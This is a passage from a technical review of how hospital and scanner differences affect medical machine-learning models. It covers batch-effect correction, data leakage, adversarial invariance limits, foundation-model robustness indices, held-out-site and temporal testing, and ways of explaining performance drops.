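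Adjusted data can mislead an analyst who treats them as though they had come from a single site. As Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) show in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, any error in the estimated shift moves all of a site's patients together. If most of the sick patients are at that site, the error looks like an effect of the disease, and a later statistical test does not account for this error.

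Suppose one laboratory batch has 50 sick and 10 healthy patients and a second has 10 sick and 50 healthy. The precision of a comparison within one batch depends on its effective sample size, 1/(1/50 + 1/10) = 8.3, so the two batches together provide 16.7. A test that ignores the batches compares 60 sick patients with 60 healthy ones, which gives 1/(1/60 + 1/60) = 30. The test therefore understates the standard error by a factor of √(30/16.7), or 1.34. If the disease has no effect, the false positive rate will be about 14% instead of the intended 5%. With 20,000 genes, that is about 2,900 false findings instead of 1,000.

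A larger study would not solve this, because the factor would still be 1.34 with ten times as many patients in the same proportions. Nygaard and colleagues confirmed the pattern by running ComBat on random numbers with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples.

They also re-analysed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two treatments. After ComBat with treatment as a covariate, 2,011 genes appeared to differ between the treatments. When they left the data unadjusted and included batch in the statistical test, only 11 did. In their reply, Towfic, Kusko and Zeskind (2016), *Letter to the Editor response*, the original investigators say the second analysis also averaged repeat measurements of the same samples, so the handling of batches may not explain the whole gap. In a less unbalanced dataset from the original ComBat paper,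 the same change of method reduced the count from 1,003 to 377.

Nygaard and colleagues recommend spreading the groups evenly across batches from the start. If it is too late for that, they advise accounting for batch in the final analysis rather than removing batch effects from the data first.

### When test patients influence the correction

A diagnosis covariate causes a different problem in prediction, because ComBat then needs the diagnosis to adjust a patient's data. In the earlier example, a measurement of 67.5 became 60 after harmonisation. Suppose 50 is the average for healthy people and the disease adds 10. If the patient is recorded as sick, ComBat compares 67.5 with 60 instead of 50, so the standardised value is 0.75 and the harmonised value is 62. The same scan therefore gives 60 or 62 depending on the diagnosis the model is meant to predict. A classifier can add up many such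 small differences, and Nieto and colleagues used 3,747 features per scan to predict age and sex. A hospital could not reproduce the result, because it does not yet know a new patient's diagnosis.

Information can also leak without a diagnosis covariate. If researchers fit ComBat to all their data before setting some patients aside for testing, the test patients influence the estimated shifts and scales. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* tested this with simulations and with scans of 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites. Fitting before the split made performance look better than it was, and in the simulations the overestimate was largest when each site was small. Researchers can prevent this leak by fitting ComBat only on the training patients in each round of cross-validation and applying the saved estimates to the test patients, as *Data leakage inflates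 prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* describes.

Nieto and colleagues propose a harmonisation method that accounts for diagnosis without needing to know the new patient's diagnosis. It harmonises the patient's data once as if the patient were sick and once as if healthy, makes a prediction from each version, and combines the predictions with a second trained model. The method reached an AUC of 0.84 for dementia and 0.86 for death from sepsis when outcomes were unequal between sites. But the test patients came from the same sites as the training patients, with the same imbalance, so recognising the site would also have raised these scores. In simulated data that contained only site effects, the method's accuracy was between 52% and 59%, where 50% is chance, so it had removed most of the shortcut but perhaps not all of it.

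### Applying ComBat at a new hospital

ComBat has no shift or scale for a hospital that was not in the data used to fit it. The shift and scale saved from an earlier fit can work for new patients on a scanner that was in that fit. Fitzgerald and Talavage tested this on brain scans of 314 adolescents from two sites and found that the saved values reduced the site differences, though less than refitting ComBat on everyone. They concluded that a study could add only a limited share of new patients this way before refitting, about 25% for one measure of water movement and 10% for another.

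A new hospital first has to collect a group of its own patients to estimate the missing values. If those patients are sicker than the training patients, ComBat will treat part of the illness as a scanner effect, as it did with hospitals A and B. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) recommends estimating the correction from healthy people only and applying it to everyone. This avoids confusing disease with site if the healthy groups are comparable. Like a correction from healthy travellers, though, it assumes that the scanner affects healthy and diseased tissue in the same way.

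When nobody has recorded which scanner produced an image, *AutoComBat* can group images by their characteristics and use the groups in place of scanner labels. The grouping can also show that a new image is unlike any in the training data, so the hospital knows the correction may not apply.

### Training a network to hide the hospital

Adversarial training tries to remove site information inside a neural network. One part of the network, the encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers. A second part predicts the diagnosis from those numbers, and a third predicts the hospital. The third part learns to identify the hospital as well as it can, while the encoder learns to minimise

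diagnosis error − λ × hospital error

where λ sets how much weight hiding the hospital receives. If training succeeds, the numbers have the same distribution at every hospital, and researchers call them an invariant representation.

In *Scanner-agnostic MRI harmonization via SSIM-guided disentanglement*, Caldera, Cavinato and Ieva (2026) used this idea in a network that redraws brain scans in a common style. They trained it on 655 scans of healthy people. On scans from 143 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 210 healthy people, redrawing raised a classifier's AUC from 0.857 to 0.899. The network also had penalties for altering the brain's structure and for altering the image's brightness, so the result does not show how much the adversarial part contributed.

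Removing hospital information from the encoder's output makes some errors unavoidable when the disease is more common at one hospital than at another. Suppose 40% of patients at hospital A and 10% at hospital B have the disease. If the output has the same distribution at both hospitals, any fixed rule based on it must flag the same share of patients at both. Flagging 40% would give false alarms to at least 30% of B's patients, and flagging 10% would miss the disease in at least 30% of A's patients. Whatever share is flagged, the two hospitals' error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points.

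Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general bound that also covers partial hiding:

error at A + error at B ≥ ½ × (distance between label distributions − distance between feature distributions)²

The bound applies when the first distance is at least as large as the second. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With perfect hiding, the second distance is 0. For prevalences of 40% and 10%, the first is 0.30, so the errors add up to at least 4.6 percentage points. This bound is much weaker than the 30 points from the direct argument, and Zhao and colleagues say that it is not necessarily the tightest.

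Removing site information can make a network much less accurate. In the chest X-rays of Zech and colleagues, the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at one hospital and 1.2% at another. If a network perfectly hid which hospital an X-ray came from, its error rates at the two hospitals would add up to at least 33 percentage points. A program that never diagnosed pneumonia would do only slightly worse, with a total of 35.4.

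Removing site information can fail even when prevalence is equal across sites. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a measurement runs from −1 to 0 at one site and from 1 to 2 at another. Patients have the disease if their value is above −0.5 at the first site or below 1.5 at the second, so the rule "between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies everyone correctly. Adding 1 at the first site and subtracting 1 at the second makes the two distributions identical, but patients with the disease now have values above 0.5 at the first site and below 0.5 at the second. Any rule that classifies a value correctly at one site therefore misclassifies the same value at the other.

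The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained networks to read digits from one collection and adapt to another in which some digits were more common. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly and then slowly fell, even as accuracy on the original kept improving. A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), calls such methods "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ".

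Instead of matching whole hospitals, developers can match sick patients with sick patients and healthy with healthy across hospitals. This avoids the conflict that arises when prevalence differs between hospitals, but it requires diagnoses from both hospitals or assumptions that replace them. Developers who have diagnoses can also sample their training data so that the disease is equally common at every site.

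### Comparisons with plain training

Adversarial training is one of many domain generalisation methods, which aim to make a model work on data from sources it has never seen. Published comparisons often favoured new methods until researchers gave plain training the same network and tuning effort. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did this with DomainBed, a test suite they introduced in the paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). No method beat plain training by more than about one percentage point on average. They also stressed that developers must choose a model's settings without looking at the test source, because they would not have a real hospital's future data.

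DomainBed consists mostly of everyday images, but a later collection, WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), includes a medical task. Networks learn to find tumours in lymph-node images from three Dutch hospitals and are then tested on images from another hospital. Plain training was about 93% accurate on held-out images from the training hospitals and 70% accurate at the new one. Three methods designed to handle shifts between data sources were between 60% and 68% accurate there. These results give no reason to prefer the three methods, but they do not show that plain training is better, because accuracy varied by several points between repeated runs.

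### How strongly pathology models encode the hospital

Many pathology tools now start from a foundation model. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, asked whether the numbers that these models produce for an image reflect the tissue more than the hospital. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar numbers and defined

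Robustness Index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

with both counts added up over all images. If 30 of the 50 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the hospital, the index is 0.75. A value above 1 means that cancer type matters more than hospital.

The researchers tested ten foundation models on 2,000 image patches from the TCGA collection, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h each scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier using the models' outputs could identify the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%.

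The hospital also affected the mistakes. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by the cancer types of its nearest neighbours and looked at the neighbours that had led to wrong answers. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the same hospital as the patch, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Later studies use a different version of the index, which runs from 0 to 1. It considers only neighbours that share either the tissue type or the hospital, but not both, and measures the fraction that share the tissue type. Its values are not comparable with the 2025 ratios. A value of 0.8 would be poor on the old scale, but on the new one it means that four out of five of these neighbours share the tissue type.

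Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, trained ten foundation models further to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every model improved. Scores on 63 whole-slide tasks also rose for all ten models, from an average of 54.9 to 56.6, and prediction of gene activity improved for nine of them. The researchers work at Waiv, which developed the method and has released two of the improved models.

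The lymph-node images also suggest that much of the hospital signal comes from equipment. In the original Phikon-v2, images from three hospitals with the same model of scanner formed one cluster, while each of the two hospitals with another scanner formed its own. After the extra training, images grouped by whether they contained a tumour, even though that training used no data from these hospitals. The method worked less well with the older Phikon, whose score on the same images rose only from 0.01 to 0.24.

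The index can also hide weak spots. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that on lymph-node images it used only 10% to 46% of the images, depending on the model, because the rest had no informative neighbours close enough to count. They propose a margin that every image receives:

margin = (distance to wrong tissue, same hospital − distance to same tissue, other hospital) / (sum of the two distances)

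Each distance is an average over the five nearest images of that kind. If the first distance is 0.3 and the second is 0.2, the margin is 0.2. A negative margin means that the hospital affects these distances more than the tissue does.

The median margin on lymph-node images ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 across 20 foundation models and was positive for 13 of them. Virchow2 tied for the highest median, but 13% of the images had a margin of zero or less with this model. A tool built on it could therefore work well on average but remain vulnerable for some tissue.

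### Encoding the hospital and using it

A model may encode the hospital without relying on it for a diagnosis. Grisi and colleagues tested how encoding relates to reliance by training simple classifiers on the foundation models' numbers while making the hospital an increasingly good predictor of the tissue label. Classifiers built on models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 on images from the training hospitals and 0.64 to 0.85 on images from elsewhere. The Robustness Index predicted the losses at the training hospitals almost as well. Strong encoding of the hospital is therefore a useful warning that accuracy could fall if a classifier learns to use the hospital as a shortcut.

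A smaller study shows why encoding alone is not enough to reject a model. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) compared seven models on nine prostate slides. The slide was easiest to identify from HistoEncoder's numbers, with 90% accuracy, but HistoEncoder also had the best accuracy on slides left out of training, at 60%. All nine slides came from one hospital, so the study concerns differences between slides and patients, not between hospitals.

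Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a more direct test in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They changed how strongly a network encoded a patient trait and checked whether its errors changed too. Their main example was age in models that detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. They added a part that predicted age and trained 125 versions of the network, some to encode age more strongly and others to encode it less. They then measured how much each version's error rates varied with the patient's age.

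In the original data, networks that encoded age more strongly had slightly more unequal errors, with a rank correlation of 0.22. The researchers then removed some patients so that those with fluid were on average 11 years older than those without, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, they found no significant link. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

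The test can also provide evidence against a suspected shortcut. A skin model encoded age strongly and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on this gap. The gap probably had another cause, such as acne looking different in older people or too few examples of older patients with acne.

Brown and colleagues tested age and race, but developers could use the same design for hospitals. They would train versions of a model that encode the hospital with varying strength, then check whether accuracy at hospitals left out of training changes with the strength of the encoding. The versions must differ widely in this strength, and the test sets must be large enough to measure errors reliably. The test would still show only whether the model's errors depend on the encoding, not how much of its accuracy comes from using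 the hospital as a shortcut.

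## Tests on held-out hospitals and later years

The accuracy that developers report depends on how much their test data have in common with the training data. A model can perform very well on new images of patients it was trained on, fairly well on new patients from the same hospitals, and poorly at a new hospital.

| Test | What developers leave out of training | What training and test data still share | Failure the test can reveal |
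|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of images | The test images | Patients, sites, period | Memorising single images |
| Split by patient at one site | The test patients | Site, period | Recognising individual patients |
| Pooled cross-validation | The test patients | All sites, period | Poor accuracy at one of the contributing sites, if results are broken down by site |
| Leave-one-site-out test | Everyone from one site | Data processing, developers' choices, usually the period | Dependence on the training sites' equipment, patients or labels |
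| Temporal test | Later patients | Site, much of its equipment and habits | Damage from new treatments, software or record-keeping |
| Fully external test | Sites that had no part in development | Sometimes the country or the definition of the disease | All of these, plus choices that suited only the developers' own data |

Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, compared three of these tests on 25,853 small images of lymph-node tissue from 51 patients at four hospitals. They trained a simple classifier to find tumours from the output of existing foundation models. With DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, the AUC was 0.998 when they split the images at random and 0.849 when they kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split. With Phikon, a model trained on tissue slides, the AUC dropped only from 1.000 to 0.990.

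Phikon's features still carried information about the patient, since for 91% of images the most similar image by those features came from the same slide (50% for DINOv2). But its tumour-related features also carried over better from one patient to another. When the researchers held out each hospital in turn, the average AUC was 0.877 with DINOv2 and 0.977 with Phikon. These averages don't necessarily mean that new hospitals are easier for DINOv2 than new patients, because this test ranks images only against others from the same hospital.

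### An error that pooled testing hid

The main part of the audit concerns liver fibrosis, scarring that doctors grade from stage 1 to stage 4 (cirrhosis). The 460 MRI examinations came from a Philips scanner (A, 157 examinations) and two Siemens scanners (B1, 230, and B2, 73). Cirrhosis accounted for 38% of examinations on A, 61% on B1 and 52% on B2. Pritha and colleagues tested a neural network that takes one series of images as input, and a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees) that uses 198 measurements of the liver's shape, brightness and texture.

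In pooled cross-validation, the forest detected cirrhosis on B2 with an AUC of 0.726. When the researchers trained it on A and B1 alone, its AUC on B2 was 0.171. Random guessing would give 0.5, so this forest had learned a pattern that was reversed on B2.

The cause was a programming error in the software that cropped each scan to the liver. For some image orientations, it placed the crop outside the liver. In 115 of the 460 examinations the crop was empty, and 189 of the measurements defaulted to zero. On A and B1, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, compared with 200 of all 387 patients on those scanners. On B2, none of the 22 affected patients had cirrhosis. A forest trained on A and B1 could therefore learn that zeros meant cirrhosis, which was wrong for every affected patient on B2.

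A rough calculation shows that this rule could account for nearly all of the failure. B2 had 38 patients with cirrhosis and 35 without, and 22 of those 35 had empty crops. If the forest ranked these 22 above everyone with cirrhosis, it would misorder 22/35, or 63%, of the pairs. If it ordered the other 37% at random, its AUC would be 0.37/2, or about 0.19. In pooled cross-validation, the training data included other affected patients from B2, so the forest could learn the opposite rule for that scanner.

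After the researchers fixed the crop, the AUC for cirrhosis on B2 was 0.568 in pooled testing and 0.519 when B2 was left out of training. Part of the original 0.726 had therefore come from the error. With pooled testing alone, the forest would have looked better with the error than after the fix.

To see whether pooled testing would miss similar errors, Pritha and colleagues deliberately corrupted the repaired measurements in 24 ways. The pooled score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, never changed by more than 0.013. The score on the held-out scanner fell by as much as 0.090. It fell most when they corrupted half of that scanner's examinations and were more likely to pick those of patients with advanced disease. An error unrelated to the disease would be harder to find this way.

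### Results on an unfamiliar scanner

Because cirrhosis was more common on some scanners than on others, Pritha and colleagues compared patients only with others from the same scanner. Each model gave a score from 0 to 2, the predicted chance of stage 2 or higher plus the predicted chance of cirrhosis. Their main measure was

within-scanner concordance = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

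where a pair is two patients from the same scanner at different stages, and the order is correct if the patient with the more advanced stage has the higher score. In the earlier example of a model that recognised only the hospital, the pooled AUC was 0.70, but this measure would be 0.50. It also uses all four stages, which matters because only five patients on B2 were at stage 1. However, larger scanners count for much more because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of patients. B2 has 16% of the patients but well under a tenth of the pairs.

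The table gives the concordance after the repair.

| Model | Test scanner also in training | Test scanner left out |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.750 | 0.646 |
| Random forest | 0.723 | 0.561 |
| Average of both | 0.754 | 0.625 |

On familiar scanners, any difference between the network and the forest could be due to chance. On unfamiliar ones, the network was clearly better, so a team that tested only on familiar scanners would have had no good reason to choose it. Performance fell most on A, where the network's AUC for cirrhosis dropped from 0.843 to 0.571. When A was left out of training, the models learned only from Siemens scanners. But A also had by far the largest share of patients at stage 1, so the difference in manufacturer may not explain the whole drop.

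The researchers could identify the scanner from the forest's measurements with an AUC of 0.995, and from the network's internal features with an AUC of 0.935. After ComBat, the first AUC was 0.999. They then trained three modified networks, which all encoded the scanner less strongly (AUCs of 0.857 to 0.928), but none transferred better. Across 13 sets of features, the rank correlation between scanner recognition and concordance on held-out scanners was −0.37, which could easily be chance. Thirteen points are too few to rule out a moderate link, and Grisi and colleagues did find one among pathology models when they made the hospital a strong predictor of the label. But in the audit's tissue images, as in the liver scans, making the site harder to recognise did not improve transfer. Standardising each hospital's features left the classifier unable to recognise the hospital, and Phikon's AUC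 at held-out hospitals fell from 0.977 to 0.929.

Operating thresholds transferred badly between scanners. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the network's accuracy for cirrhosis was 61.8% on A, 39.1% on B1 and 47.9% on B2, the same as a program that never diagnosed cirrhosis would score. Choosing the best cut-off for each scanner using its own diagnoses raised accuracy to 64.3%, 73.9% and 71.2%. The researchers also tried a cut-off that flags the same share of patients as had cirrhosis in the training data. This lowered accuracy on A to 54.1%, because about 59% of patients on the other two scanners had cirrhosis, compared with 38% on A.

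Training on some labelled examinations from the new scanner helped more. Adding 40 from A to the forest's training data raised its AUC for stage 2 or higher on A's other patients from 0.566 to 0.773. On B2, adding 40 labelled examinations raised the AUC for cirrhosis only from 0.533 to 0.595.

Even the held-out results may be too favourable to the network. Pritha and colleagues had checked both models on B2 while designing them, so B2 had influenced their choices even when it was left out of the training data. The network's AUC for cirrhosis on B2 was higher with B2 left out of training (0.717) than with it included (0.587), although single training runs varied from 0.475 to 0.726. The network still scored higher than the forest when the researchers excluded B2. The software that outlined the liver was also developed using images from every scanner. Nobody has yet tested the conclusions on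 data from elsewhere.

### When a model fails in a new group of patients

Models that use no images can also fail to transfer. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks. The trials had 1,513 patients with the necessary follow-up, and the models used 217 predictors, such as symptoms and blood tests. Balanced accuracy, which is 0.50 for guessing, was 0.72 on the patients used for training and 0.60 in cross-validation within a trial. It was 0.54 both when a model trained on one trial predicted outcomes in another and when a model trained on four trials predicted outcomes in the fifth.

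Chekroud and colleagues suggest that patients differed too much between trials, that the trials collected too little data or the wrong data, or that outcomes depended on details of how each trial was run. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, propose that the models had too many predictors. They pooled patients from 18 trials and drew training and test groups from the pool, so differences between trials could not explain a poor result. One method had a balanced accuracy of 0.58 with 33 predictors, and adding 184 columns of random numbers lowered it to 0.54. For another method, adding 104 such columns lowered it from 0.61 to 0.53. When they left out each trial in turn, 16 of the 18 results were within the range expected from random splits.

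Having too many predictors cannot fully explain the lower scores in other trials, because the models that scored 0.60 within a trial used the same 217 predictors and were trained on fewer patients. But Chekroud and colleagues chose the best of 400 settings using the same held-out patients they used to calculate that score, so 0.60 is somewhat too high and the true loss from moving to another trial may be small. Models in this field can also predict outcomes across groups of patients with modest accuracy. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, models of remission had a balanced accuracy of 62% to 69% in two groups of patients with psychosis, and 64% to 66% when each model was tested on the other group.

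Performance can fall much more with medical images. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of network on each of four public X-ray collections and tested them on all four. The table gives the average AUC over six labels for one of the networks, DenseNet161.

| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert (Stanford) | Tested on MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | Tested on NIH | Tested on PadChest (Spain) |
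|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| NIH | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

Differences in labeling explain at most some of these falls. The researchers had to match categories by hand, for example by counting any "mass" or "nodule" in the NIH data as lung cancer. But the same software labeled CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and the network trained on MIMIC-CXR still did no better than guessing on CheXpert. Results also depended heavily on the type of network. Of those trained on MIMIC-CXR, ResNet101 reached 0.860 on PadChest and DenseNet161 only 0.490. The researchers trained each network only once per collection, so chance may explain part of that gap. Given the liver audit, an AUC near 0.5 for findings as visible as an enlarged heart is also a reason to check for an error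 in the data processing.

Rafferty and Rajan kept the thresholds from the training collection, as a hospital without its own labelled data would have to. On other collections, most networks flagged far too many patients. A ResNet50 trained on CheXpert had 84% sensitivity and 79% specificity on that collection, but 90% sensitivity and 32% specificity on MIMIC-CXR.

Accuracy can depend as much on how far a new hospital is from the old ones as on whether it is new. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, ten networks lost only a little accuracy at an unfamiliar British hospital trust, but did badly on data from other countries. Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, found the same with models trained in Oxford to detect COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. AUCs were between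 0.757 and 0.817 at four British trusts, but a neural network's AUC was only 0.577 at a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 at one in Hanoi.

The Vietnamese hospitals treated only infectious diseases and took the most severe cases of COVID-19. Between 65% and 75% of their patients had the virus, compared with 4% to 12% in Britain. Telling COVID-19 from other serious infections is probably harder than identifying it among general admissions. A model trained from scratch in Ho Chi Minh City reached an AUC of only 0.664, and the Oxford model reached 0.707 after further training on local patients. Much of the gap with the British results therefore remained even after training on the hospital's own patients, although these models had less local data to learn from. In Hanoi, some diagnoses came from less reliable rapid tests, but the AUC was 0.492 when only laboratory tests were used for comparison,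 so the rapid-test labels were not the main problem.

In other cases the label may be the main problem. Selzam, Häring and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-based differentiation of essential and dystonic tremor*, tried to tell two kinds of tremor apart using motion sensors on patients' hands. Accuracy was up to 90.2% at one centre, 78.3% at another and 71.7% at a third, but 69.0% for all three together. The researchers had processed all the recordings in the same way, so they blame differences in how experts diagnose the two conditions. But each centre had used its own sensors and settings, so differences in acquisition could also be responsible. The 90.2% may also be inflated, because the researchers chose the best of more than 6,000 features at each centre and had only 64 patients in all. *Phenotypical Differentiation of Tremor Using Time Series Feature Extraction and Machine Learning* gives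 their explanation some support. It reports success across centres with a similar method in Parkinson's disease, which may be easier to diagnose consistently.

### Testing on later years

A temporal test trains a model on earlier patients and tests it on later ones. A random split across all years would let the model learn from patients treated after the ones it is tested on, which is impossible in practice. Yang and colleagues trained the Oxford model on patients from before the pandemic and from the first wave, then tested it on Oxford's second wave. The AUC was about 0.79, similar to the results at the other British trusts. They had set the threshold for a sensitivity of 85%, but the neural network caught only 72% of Oxford's second-wave cases.

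The models of kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals were tested over a much longer period, and they increasingly overestimated risk between 2003 and 2012. Van Calster and colleagues report that the overestimation grew with every method the researchers had used, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. The share of patients who developed a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have overestimated the risk by about a quarter. Patients also became older, and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer, which may have raised the predicted risks while the true risk was falling.

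A yearly series like this shows when a model began to go wrong. A slow drift fits gradual changes in patients or treatment, while a jump in the month of a software upgrade would point to a change in data acquisition. But hospitals often change several things at once, so the timing may not identify the cause. A temporal test at one hospital cannot show how the model would do at another. A leave-one-site-out test can, but its data usually all come from the same years, so it does not show how the model would do later. Testing on later patients from a left-out hospital covers both, although a poor result then has more possible causes. Tests on past records also cannot show whether the software would run on live data, which a silent trial is meant to check.

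### Predicting performance at the next hospital

A hospital considering a model that has been tested at several hospitals needs to know how much the results vary between them, as well as the average. Some of that variation is chance, because each hospital tests a limited number of patients.

Suppose ten hospitals have an average AUC of 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.03. Subtracting the squares, as in the earlier example of repeat scans, gives a true standard deviation between hospitals of √(0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.04. The average also has an uncertainty of its own, 0.05/√10 = 0.016. A 95% prediction interval, the range expected for one new hospital, combines the two:

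average ± t × √(between-hospital SD² + uncertainty of the average²) = 0.85 ± 2.26 × √(0.04² + 0.016²)

The result is roughly 0.75 to 0.95. The multiplier t comes from standard tables and is larger when there are fewer hospitals. A confidence interval for the average would be only 0.81 to 0.89, but it answers a different question and would give the new hospital too much confidence. With three hospitals instead of ten, t is 4.30 and the prediction interval would run from 0.64 to above 1, which is almost no information. (An AUC can't exceed 1, so analysts often transform it before doing the calculation.)

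Prediction intervals can also show which problems the same correction would reduce at most hospitals. For the model of COVID-19 deaths that Van Calster and colleagues discuss, the prediction interval for the AUC was 0.63 to 0.87. The calibration slope, which is below 1 when predicted risks are too extreme, averaged 0.50, with a prediction interval of 0.34 to 0.66. The predicted risks would therefore be too extreme at almost any hospital, and shrinking them towards the average should help everywhere. But the ratio of actual to predicted deaths varied so widely between hospitals that no single correction to the overall level of risk would suit them all.

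A prediction interval assumes that the new hospital resembles the ones already tested. The neural network's AUCs at the four British trusts had an average of about 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.017, which gives an interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.85. The AUCs at both Vietnamese hospitals were far below that range. Each hospital also needs enough patients for a reliable result. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller of the two groups, sick or healthy. In the liver audit, scanner B2 had five patients without substantial fibrosis, and its result alone changed which model had the best average AUC.

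### Correcting for the mix of patients

Patients with similar risks are harder to rank, which can lower a model's AUC considerably even if it predicts every patient's risk exactly. Suppose that at one hospital half of the patients have a 10% risk of disease and half have a 70% risk. At another, half have a 30% risk and half have a 50% risk. At both hospitals 40% of patients are ill, and the model's predictions match every patient's true risk.

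Of 1,000 patients at the first hospital, the higher-risk half contains 350 of the 400 who are ill (87.5%) and 150 of the 600 who are healthy (25%). The model has only two scores, so its AUC is 0.5 + (0.875 − 0.25)/2 = 0.81. At the second hospital the shares are 62.5% and 41.7%, so the AUC is 0.60.

Researchers should therefore check how much the patients differ before blaming the model. In a 2015 framework, Debray and colleagues suggested training a second model to predict which dataset a patient came from. If it can't, the patients are similar in the recorded traits. If it can, researchers can reweight the original test patients to resemble the new ones. For example, if people over 70 make up 20% of the original patients and 40% of the new ones, each older patient counts twice and each younger patient counts 0.75 times. The original model's AUC on the reweighted patients estimates how it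 would perform on the new mix if nothing else had changed. Any further fall at the new hospital needs another explanation, such as equipment, labels or traits nobody recorded.

In the test of 104 cardiovascular models, adjusting for patient characteristics raised the median AUC in new data only from 0.64 to 0.68. The recorded characteristics did not explain the remaining fall of 0.08.

Age, sex and reason for referral are safer traits for calculating the expected AUC when the question is about equipment, because a scanner can't alter them. A shortcut is to use the spread of the model's own predicted risks in the new data. In the earlier example, the second scanner halved every risk and so also narrowed their spread. The shortcut would make the scanner's effect look like greater similarity among the patients.

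Researchers can also choose test hospitals based on the patients they treat. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) does this with American intensive-care records, testing at hospitals whose patients are younger, older or of different ethnic backgrounds, and at one whose patients are close to average. A drop in performance at the last hospital would be hard to attribute to age or ethnicity.

### Dividing a fall in accuracy into parts

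If both hospitals have confirmed diagnoses, researchers can estimate how much of a fall in performance comes from each kind of change. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the fall into three parts. They compare error rates only for the kinds of patients that both hospitals have, which they call the shared distribution. If a kind of patient makes up a fraction p of the old hospital's patients and q of the new one's, its weight in the shared distribution is proportional to p × q/(p + q). The weight is large when both hospitals have many such patients and zero when either has none.

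In this invented example, the new hospital has an intensive-care unit and the old one does not.

| Kind of patient | Share, old | Share, new | Error rate, old | Error rate, new | Shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 40% | 10% | 15% | 2/3 |
| Urgent | 20% | 40% | 30% | 35% | 1/3 |
| Intensive care | 0% | 20% | – | 50% | 0 |

The overall error rate is 14% at the old hospital and 30% at the new one. With the shared weights, it is 16.7% using the old hospital's error rates and 21.7% using the new hospital's. The increase of 16 points therefore has three parts:

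- 16.7 − 14 = 2.7 points, because the new hospital has more of the urgent patients who were already difficult.
- 21.7 − 16.7 = 5.0 points, because the model makes more errors on the same kinds of patients.
- 30 − 21.7 = 8.3 points, mostly because of intensive-care patients, whom the model had never seen.

Retraining with more weight on urgent patients might reduce the first part, and data from intensive care might reduce the last. Differences in scanners, in labels and in the disease itself would all appear in the middle part. For real data with many variables, Cai and colleagues estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals apart.

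This method can fail if researchers apply it directly to images. When a classifier can identify the scanner from any image, the two hospitals' images have almost no overlap, which leaves no shared group to compare. Cai and colleagues allow other variables in place of the model's inputs. Using patient characteristics, as in the example, keeps the two hospitals comparable and puts the scanner's effect in the middle part.

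Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, estimate which variables are responsible for a fall in a model's accuracy. They studied a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for general patients and 53% for patients with heart failure, and most of the fall came from differences in the patients' characteristics. In a simple comparison of averages, nearly every variable differed between the groups, but the new method picked out two diagnoses, one for conditions caused by drugs or toxins and one for mental illness or substance use in remission. Doctors found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

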